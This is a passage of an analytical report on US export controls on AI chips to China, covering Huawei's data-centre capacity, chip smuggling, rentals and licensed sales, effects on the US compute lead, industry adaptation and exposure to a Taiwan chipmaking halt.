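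Some evidence counts against a general shortage. Media reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. AI Frontiers attributes this partly to state-owned companies that run their data centres badly, and perhaps to firms that bought chips for political reasons. DeepSeek can therefore be short of chips while a provincial telecoms company leaves its own unused.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger gives a more concrete measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. They inferred which chips the site used from what Huawei was selling at the time. They estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to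 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites in their search were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The world's largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later, mostly with 910Cs, but a teardown of that chip found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Horinger therefore does not yet show that China can equip a large data centre with chips made entirely at home. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100e there in early 2028, when a building with the new Ascend 950 chips should open.

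*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats concentrated compute as more important than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match a training run on about 100,000 GPUs, and might keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Horinger now has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, so China has reached 100,000 by count. But the frontier has since advanced, and RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is more than two thirds of the 910Cs Huawei will make this year.

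### Would the largest clusters be in China?

Supporters of the controls argue that without them the world's largest AI clusters might be Chinese. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would flow into China, which would then quickly overtake the United States. That number is far too high for any single year, since Nvidia will make only 5.9 million chips for the whole world in 2026.

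Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100 equivalents, at least five times what Huawei will make. Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, has about 1.1 million, so China could have built a larger one by putting a quarter of one year's purchases in one place. Electricity probably wouldn't have stopped it, since *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy.

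China might not have kept the record for the largest data centre for long. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that a Chinese company with 750,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips at one site would have three times the capacity of the largest data centre then operating. Less than a year later, Colossus 2 was about one and a half times the size of that hypothetical site. The claim is plausible if it means that some of the largest clusters would be Chinese. To hold first place consistently, China would have to concentrate its chips much more than the United States does.

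The argument also assumes that Chinese companies would have had the money to buy the chips. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, which McGuire explains mainly by China's lack of chips. But the spending ratio is almost the same as the compute ratio of 7.2, so it cannot show whether chips or money is the limit. Liang's remark supports McGuire's explanation, at least for DeepSeek.

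The effect on the lead depends on how many chips China would have bought. The figures below apply the earlier formula to different shares of world compute, assuming China's extra chips would have come proportionally from all other countries. The last column uses the faster catch-up rate MIRI estimated.

| China's share of compute without controls | US-to-China compute ratio | Months the controls add to the lead | Months added with faster catch-up |
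|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as now | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

Assuming China would otherwise have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales, the chip ban would add roughly two to six months to the US lead. An effect of this size is easy to miss on benchmarks, which may be why AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. It is also consistent with the view of Gregory Allen of CSIS, a supporter of the controls, who wrote that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, according to Fortune (2025).

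The figures leave out the controls on chipmaking tools. AI Frontiers argues that with extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, ahead of Samsung and Intel. That is possible, though TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips, so second place would not require a large share. Intel has these machines and hasn't come close to TSMC, so the machines alone would not have made SMIC equal to TSMC.

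### Where the withheld chips go

Keeping chips from China helps other buyers only if they want more chips than they can get. In late 2025 Nvidia could barely meet American demand, McGuire wrote, and the shortage has continued since. During such a shortage, nearly every chip kept from China goes to another customer. The Foundation for American Innovation expected that ending the controls would raise chip prices for American companies and sharply lower them for Chinese companies.

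The controls lengthen the American lead mostly by reducing China's compute, though they also modestly increase America's. If China had 20 to 25% of world compute instead of 10%, the American share would fall from 72% to between 60 and 64%. By this estimate, the controls give American developers 12 to 20% more compute, which brings the frontier forward by two to four weeks.

Some of what the controls withhold from China is of little use elsewhere. In 2024, Nvidia sold China about a million deliberately weakened chips, which customers who could buy the full versions had little reason to want. Factories can switch to making stronger chips, but only for later orders. Much of the memory Huawei stockpiled was an older type than leading American chips use, so banning its sale earlier would have hurt Huawei without giving Nvidia much that it needed.

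If American companies ran short of electricity or money before chips, Nvidia could not replace the Chinese sales it lost to export controls, and might order less from its suppliers. The tool controls have the opposite effect on investment. AI Frontiers argues that without them, a large, state-backed SMIC would have driven down profits in advanced chipmaking, so Western manufacturers would have built fewer factories.

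## Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

China still gets many American-designed chips despite the export controls, so the supply shock is smaller than the rules would suggest. Suppose a ban withholds 1 million H100e from a country that has 1 million of its own. The ban halves the country's compute and, at tenfold annual growth, adds 3.6 months to its rival's lead. If half of the withheld chips arrive anyway, the ban adds only 1.5 months. A 50% leak undoes almost 60% of the effect because each extra chip reduces the lead more when the country has fewer chips.

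Chinese developers get restricted chips in three main ways. Smugglers bring them into China, data centres abroad rent them out, and the US government licenses some sales.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

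Smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and then reach buyers in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. On the supply side, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted. About half of that comes from one US indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI lowered the alleged total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

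On the buyers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors. This gave a median of 700,000. The combined median is closer to this estimate than to the first, even though Epoch AI gave the first more weight, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up.

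The most uncertain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The alleged amounts are also uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

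An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the median for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of the grey market from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker support for either figure.

Customs records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or nearly a third of the median estimate. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through another port. But selling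 banned chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters do.

Seizures have been small by comparison. Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under US pressure, and in October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is fewer than 1,000 H100e at the same prices. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases are evidence that smuggling continued, but they are too few to show its scale.

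### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could rent the same chip in a foreign data centre. The controls covered the sale and movement of chips, but a rented chip stays where it is and the customer uses it over the internet. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

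US officials knew about this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, could have attached conditions to chip exports but had not, probably because it saw no imminent threat. Carnegie also suggested that the gap might be deliberate, because rentals let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved market share for American cloud services and left Washington able to cut off access later.

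Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If China also had 660,000 smuggled H100e, the median estimate, Chinese companies would need to rent roughly 400,000 more to match Grunewald's estimate. This figure is rough because it combines estimates from different dates.

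Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. BIS will review applications case by case rather than banning these exports outright. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

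According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for significant compute is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that US regulators use. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100e, or less than 1% of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Linked data centres count as one.

The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it provides more than the threshold to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is American.

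Chinese companies can probably still rent chips inside the United States. Before the rule, Carnegie pointed out that selling chips to a company for use in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent.

Megaspeed's case suggests that enforcement could be slow. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, after stalling for months, according to Rhodium Group.

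BIS may also be reluctant to enforce the new rule. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to TechSpot, McGuire took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end". BIS will still decide which data centres get licences.

### Licensed sales

US policy on direct sales has changed several times since the start of 2025. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier controls. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s from 2024 until April 2025, when the United States imposed a licence requirement. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amount to about 220,000 H100e. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted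 H20 imports itself, and sales did not resume.

Washington next turned to the H200, which has the same rated performance as the H100. It agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to China, and the terms appeared in January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It would now review them case by case for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, if the exporter met several conditions:

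- American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips.
- Production for China would not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Shipments of each product to China would not exceed half of those to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export.

BIS still presumed it would deny license applications for Chinese companies' sites outside China. The U.S. government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

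If China could buy half as many of each chip as American customers buy, the compute ratio would eventually approach two to one, an American lead of only 3.6 months. But the rule excludes Nvidia's newer and much faster chips, which make up most of the new American supply.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the third quarter of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that on November 17 Nvidia told analysts it had stopped shipping them and that its forecast included no further sales. If each chip sold for about $25,000, the price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the quarter's sales come to roughly 100,000 H100e, about a ninth of what Huawei will make all year.

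### How much lead these chips give back

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model of access to AI models to argue that a restriction delays only those who have no other way to get what it withholds. When someone has several independent routes, the rates at which the routes succeed add up. If one route takes 12 months on average and another takes six, someone who tries both will wait four months on average. Closing the slower route adds only two months, but closing both could make the wait endless.

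Applying L = ln(R)/g to China's chips gives a similar pattern. Without H20s, smuggling or rentals, China would have had about 980,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The table shows how much each source shortens the American lead at tenfold annual growth.

| Source | H100e | Months given back if it is the only source | Months given back if the others are also open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
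| Chips rented abroad | About 400,000 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Licensed H20s | 220,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| All three | About 1.3 million | 4.4 | |

Closing all three sources would add 4.4 months to the lead. The separate effects in the last column add up to only 3.3 months because each closure matters more when China has fewer alternatives left. The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's range implies that smuggling shortens the lead by 0.9 to 3.6 months when the other sources are open. If China catches up as fast as MIRI estimates, all three sources together shorten the lead by only about two months.

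Third-quarter H200 sales had a much smaller effect, shortening the lead by a week at most. A full year of sales at that pace would have shortened it by less than a month.

The earlier estimate that the chip ban adds two to six months to the American lead accounts for some of this leakage, because China's 10% share of compute includes smuggled chips that appear in customs records. Perfectly enforced controls would therefore have lengthened the lead by more.

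### Whether to sell

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues that tighter export controls push China towards self-reliance, and that selling it chips keeps it dependent on American compute. Opponents of the sales reply that the United States would be giving a rival the input it most lacks. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, called compute China's "principal chokepoint" in the AI race. Critics cited by The Cipher Brief add that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI meant to replace their own.

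For now, licensed sales of Nvidia chips add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. In the longer run, competition from Nvidia could reduce the money available for Chinese chip factories. But China showed with the H20 that it will limit its own purchases, so the United States cannot make China dependent on American chips simply by offering to sell them.

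Sales also provide less leverage than rentals. If the United States stopped selling H200s, those already in China would keep running, but a cloud company can cut off a rented chip overnight. Losing 400,000 rented H100e would immediately set Chinese developers back by about a month.

In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, the United States uses this advantage by letting Chinese companies rent chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces the limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table converts Rhodium Group's projected compute ratios, which count rented chips as Chinese compute, into months, assuming tenfold annual growth.

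| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 (10 months) | 5 to 1 (8 months) | 3 to 1 (6 months) |
| Strict | 12 to 1 (13 months) | 17 to 1 (15 months) | 5 to 1 (8 months) |

Strict enforcement lengthens the US lead in 2030 by more than six months if Chinese production grows slowly and by less than three if it grows quickly. Huang's argument implies that the policy also affects production. If strict controls caused fast growth and sales would have kept it slow, both policies would lead to the same five-to-one ratio in 2030. The strict policy would still give the United States a longer lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry.

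That outcome would require Chinese factories to respond strongly to lost Nvidia sales. Since shortages of tools and memory limit Huawei's output, extra orders would probably not help it much before 2030.

Both policies depend on stopping smuggling and unregulated rentals. If Chinese companies could get the same chips elsewhere, they would have little reason to rent from American providers, which Washington can monitor. Rhodium Group expects that the United States won't fully commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence in the White House keeps shifting between supporters and opponents of the controls.

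## How Chinese developers and US firms adapt to chip controls

The estimate that the chip ban adds two to six months to the American lead holds constant everything except China's chip supply. Critics of the controls argue that both sides adapt in ways that erode the lead over time. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. A shortage of compute rewards developers whose algorithms need less of it. And American chip firms lose Chinese revenue that could have paid for research.

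Jensen Huang made this case while he was chief executive of Nvidia, a post he has since left, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The consultant Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls have sped up Chinese substitution and reduced American firms' market share and research budgets. He adds that the US government never weighed the costs and benefits of its October 2022 rules.

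### A guaranteed market for Chinese chips

Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to buy Chinese chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute at 90% and finds that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. A developer who can't get enough Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei and help make its chips usable. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to adapt code written for Nvidia's software, and the problems they solve there make it easier for the next customer to switch.

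Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have gained customers too. Their share of the Chinese market rose from under 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls. Since December 2025, Chinese chipmakers that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls inadvertently sped up this push. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, and the government has invested heavily since, so the controls caused only part of the growth.

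The best evidence that export controls cause innovation comes from an older US rule, which in 2007 restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Research spending in the first group rose by 49% relative to the second, and patent applications rose by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

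One weakness of the comparison is that US officials chose which products to drop mainly by military relevance, and Beijing may already have been favouring militarily relevant industries. Patents and research spending also measure effort rather than success. The restricted firms' total imports of the controlled goods fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Higher patent counts don't establish that Chinese suppliers filled it.

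To erode the American lead, Chinese chips would have to replace the compute that the controls keep out of China. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output with what Nvidia would sell to China if China still made up 20 to 25% of Nvidia's business, as it did before the controls.

| Year | Huawei's output, in H100e | Nvidia's sales to China at the old share, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
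| 2026 | 880,000 | 4.6 to 5.8 million |
| 2028 | About 1 million, from Chinese HBM alone | 20 to 25 million |
| 2030 | 12 to 18 million, in an optimistic scenario | At least 20 to 25 million, unless Nvidia's output falls after 2028 |

This comparison favors the critics because it attributes all of Huawei's chip production to the controls. Even so, Huawei doesn't replace the lost Nvidia sales by 2030. The old share may overstate what China would have bought, however, since Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and might have limited other purchases. If China had bought only half as much from Nvidia, Huawei's output in the optimistic scenario would replace those imports in 2030.

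### Efficient algorithms under scarcity

A chip shortage may also change what software developers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such a change in policy documents, model releases, research papers, patents and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted GitHub forks, which are copies of a code repository that developers make to use or change it. They compared the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, the expansion of those controls in October 2023 and another revision in December 2024.

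In the five weeks around these events, weekly forks per repository related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra fork per repository every seven or eight weeks. It was largest around the export controls that directly restricted compute. Jin and colleagues also tracked repositories unrelated to language models to separate the effect from general changes in GitHub activity.

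They describe the result as consistent with a response to US policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy caused it. With only four events, anything else that happened at the same time could explain the pattern. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls, and a popular Chinese release would also produce a jump in forks. The CHIPS and Science Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking, and the five weeks after it overlap with the five weeks before the October 2022 controls.

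The classification by country is also crude. Jin and colleagues inferred each fork's country from the time of day, counting forks made in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and the rest as American. If they used universal time, as GitHub's records do, they counted every fork made during Europe's working day as Chinese.

Their second result is that Chinese research shifted towards compute efficiency after October 2022. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for topics such as model compression, faster inference, efficient fine-tuning and AI on small devices, then subtracted the American count from the Chinese one. But they used raw counts, and Chinese AI research as a whole has grown faster than American AI research. Suppose both countries devote 10% of their papers to efficiency. If China's total rises from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while the American total stays at 1,000,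 China will publish 100 more efficiency papers than the US without any change in emphasis.

The weaker claim, that chip scarcity doesn't slow Chinese algorithmic progress, has better support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past algorithmic advances had required and concluded that rival states probably have enough hardware to keep making such advances under export controls.

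Whether the advances close the gap depends on who can use them. Suppose a Chinese developer finds a method that halves the computation a model needs. China's effective compute doubles, which at tenfold annual growth cuts the American lead by 3.6 months. If the developer publishes the method and American labs adopt it, their effective compute doubles too. The lead returns to its old length, but both countries are 3.6 months ahead of where they would have been without the method.

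DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, and both Chinese and US developers have used them. DeepSeek's attention method, released in 2024, let its model keep track of a text with 93% less memory than an earlier DeepSeek model needed. Moonshot then used the method in Kimi K2. DeepSeek also published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power, which Nvidia used to train its own Llama-Nemotron Ultra model in 2025. Moonshot has also drawn on US work, training Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published in 2024.

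Some Chinese methods help Chinese developers more than American ones. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, chips that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with US rules. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek compensated by improving how the chips divided the work. An American lab with full-speed connections gains less from that workaround. But the leading American labs publish less about their own methods, so they can combine Chinese ideas with ideas that Chinese developers don't have. They are also likely to notice useful Chinese ideas, since Jin and colleagues found that American researchers, including those at companies, engage widely with Chinese open models.

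Faster progress that both countries share would still shorten the lead slightly. If algorithms improved fourfold a year instead of threefold, a compute ratio of 7.2 would give a lead of 9.2 months instead of 10.3.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. The models show that a developer can do a lot with limited compute, but a rival with the same methods and seven times the compute can do more. The paper's conclusion would follow if extra compute stopped being very useful. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* raises this possibility, warning that China could look for algorithms so efficient that the chip controls matter much less.

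### Revenue and research at American firms

The argument about American firms is that controls reduce their revenue and that lower revenue reduces their research. The evidence is much stronger for the effect of controls on revenue than for the effect of lower revenue on research.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American suppliers when the US government put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. In 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, the suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion. Compared with firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and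 did not find new customers elsewhere over the next three years. The listed Chinese companies did find new suppliers, most of them Chinese.

These results don't establish that American innovation suffered. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, and research spending is not among the study's main outcomes. The share price data end in 2022, before the AI boom made chips so scarce that Nvidia could sell withheld chips to other customers. The revenue estimate also excludes 17 suppliers whose share price reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. Excluding them could exaggerate the losses, although the study reports similar but noisier results with all suppliers included.

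CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* measured research spending at the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index, grouping them by what their managers had told investors about the controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the next two years than in the previous two, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. Both groups had increased their spending by about 30% after the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

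*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes the CSIS study as a sign that controls strengthened American firms, but the study can't support that conclusion. The October 2022 controls applied to AI chips and the tools to make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. The sample also includes only companies still in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had declined too far to qualify. The study does show that the controls did not prevent a large increase in research.

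The most alarming figures come from a modeled scenario in *Decoupling Risks*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, in which American firms lose all their chip sales to China, including ordinary chips for phones and cars. In the first year, they lose $77 billion of their $318 billion revenue. The model assumes that they find no other buyers and keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, so research spending falls from $56 billion to about $43 billion. Actual US policy is much narrower. In ITIF's mildest scenario, American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue, and research spending falls by only about $1 billion.

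The industry has also grown far beyond ITIF's 2024 baseline. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reported worldwide sales of $518 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $631 billion in all of 2024. Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, an annual rate of $463 billion. ITIF had projected that all American chip firms together would earn $396 billion five years after its baseline if there were no decoupling. Nvidia expects $130 billion in the following quarter without any sales of data-centre computing products to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

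Nvidia might have earned even more with China as a customer, but it isn't short of money for research. Its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about twice what ITIF expected the whole American industry to cut from research in a year under full decoupling.

American toolmakers are more vulnerable because they sell to chip factories, and China has been building many of these factories. Triolo expects the controls to cripple the toolmakers, but trade figures don't show a collapse so far. The Internet Governance Project reports that the American share of China's chipmaking equipment imports fell from 23% to 9% in ten years. But total imports grew almost fivefold to $51.1 billion, so the value of those from America roughly doubled. The greater danger is that Chinese toolmakers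 use their protected home market to become strong exporters. Triolo writes that they already compete with American firms abroad.

### Whether the controls widen or erode the lead

Over the next one to two years, the controls will almost certainly widen the American lead. Huawei makes too few chips to replace those the controls block, American labs can adopt the methods Chinese developers publish, and Nvidia has ample money for research. Some critics partly agree. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese developers' compute, and the Internet Governance Project notes that the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

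Triolo doubts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI at all, citing the steady release of advanced Chinese models. Tests with secret questions are one way to check. If Chinese models' lag on such tests fell from eight or ten months to two or three while China's share of compute stayed near 10%, better algorithms would be making up for the missing chips, and Triolo's doubts would be justified.

The two sides disagree more about the years to 2030. Blablová and Rahman expect problems with manufacturing and software to keep China at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that the controls will matter more over time, because China won't be able to pool enough chips for training runs that need millions. Huang, Triolo and the Internet Governance Project expect Chinese substitutes to weaken the controls instead.

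The output estimates suggest a wider American lead through 2030, though the controls could have less effect towards the end of the decade if Chinese production grows quickly. Tracking Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's, which is just under 4% in 2026, would help to settle the disagreement. A fall to 1 or 2% by 2028 would support CSIS, while a rise above 10% would be strong evidence for the critics.

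After 2030, the controls could plausibly leave the United States with a smaller lead than it would have had without them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. The outcome for chips depends most on lithography. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and hoped to use it for mass production by 2027. If Chinese factories can mass-produce advanced chips with such machines, the United States will lose much of its power to limit Chinese compute.

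Even that would not prove the controls had backfired, because China might have built the same industry without them. A better test would be which chips Chinese developers bought if both governments let them choose freely. If they went back to Nvidia, the controls would have delayed China without creating a lasting rival. If most stayed with Huawei, the critics' argument about a guaranteed market would look much stronger.

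## What a halt of Taiwanese chipmaking would do to each side

Export controls have reduced China's use of Taiwanese factories while the AI boom has increased America's. If Taiwan stopped making chips, American developers would lose nearly all their new compute, but Huawei could keep producing on the mainland. China's economy as a whole would still probably suffer more than America's, because so many Chinese factories build chips into other goods.

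### What each side takes from Taiwan

TSMC makes and packages nearly every leading American AI chip, and American companies also depend on Taiwan for whole servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) counts 150 Taiwanese partners behind Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. AMD's rival system, Helios, relies on Taiwanese packaging and server companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño.

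Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking differ widely. ITIF (2025) puts it at 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips, citing a 2023 working paper. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates 62% from 2024 capacity data. Taiwan's share of AI chips is closer to 92%, because much of the advanced capacity elsewhere makes other products. Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors, for example, and Samsung makes about a third of the processors for its own phones.

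TSMC's plant in Arizona is the most direct substitute. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first wafer of its Blackwell chips made there, but the chips still need packaging, most of which happens in Taiwan. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips at less than 3%, and estimates that announced plants could give the country nearly 30% of production of the most advanced chips by 2032. President Trump expects half of all chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations points to shortages of labour and water, and doubts that Arizona will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

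China's AI developers rely less on Taiwanese chipmaking each year. Huawei's newest chips depend mainly on SMIC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by rated performance.

China and Taiwan may each end what remains of their advanced chip trade. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign factories. In June, Taiwan was considering a criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*). The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent or buy under licence are also made in Taiwan, so a halt would end that supply too.

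### Why China's economy is more exposed

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the study, traced chips through input-output tables and modelled a Taiwan shock and a decoupling of the two economies.

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents on chips for every dollar of cars it produces. It also spends 10 cents on electronics, whose makers spend 20% of their revenue on chips. The electronics therefore contain another 2 cents of chips, and the carmaker depends on chips twice as much as its own purchases suggest. The electronics makers' suppliers may use chips too, and so may the suppliers of those suppliers. If the matrix A holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the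 sum over all these rounds is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

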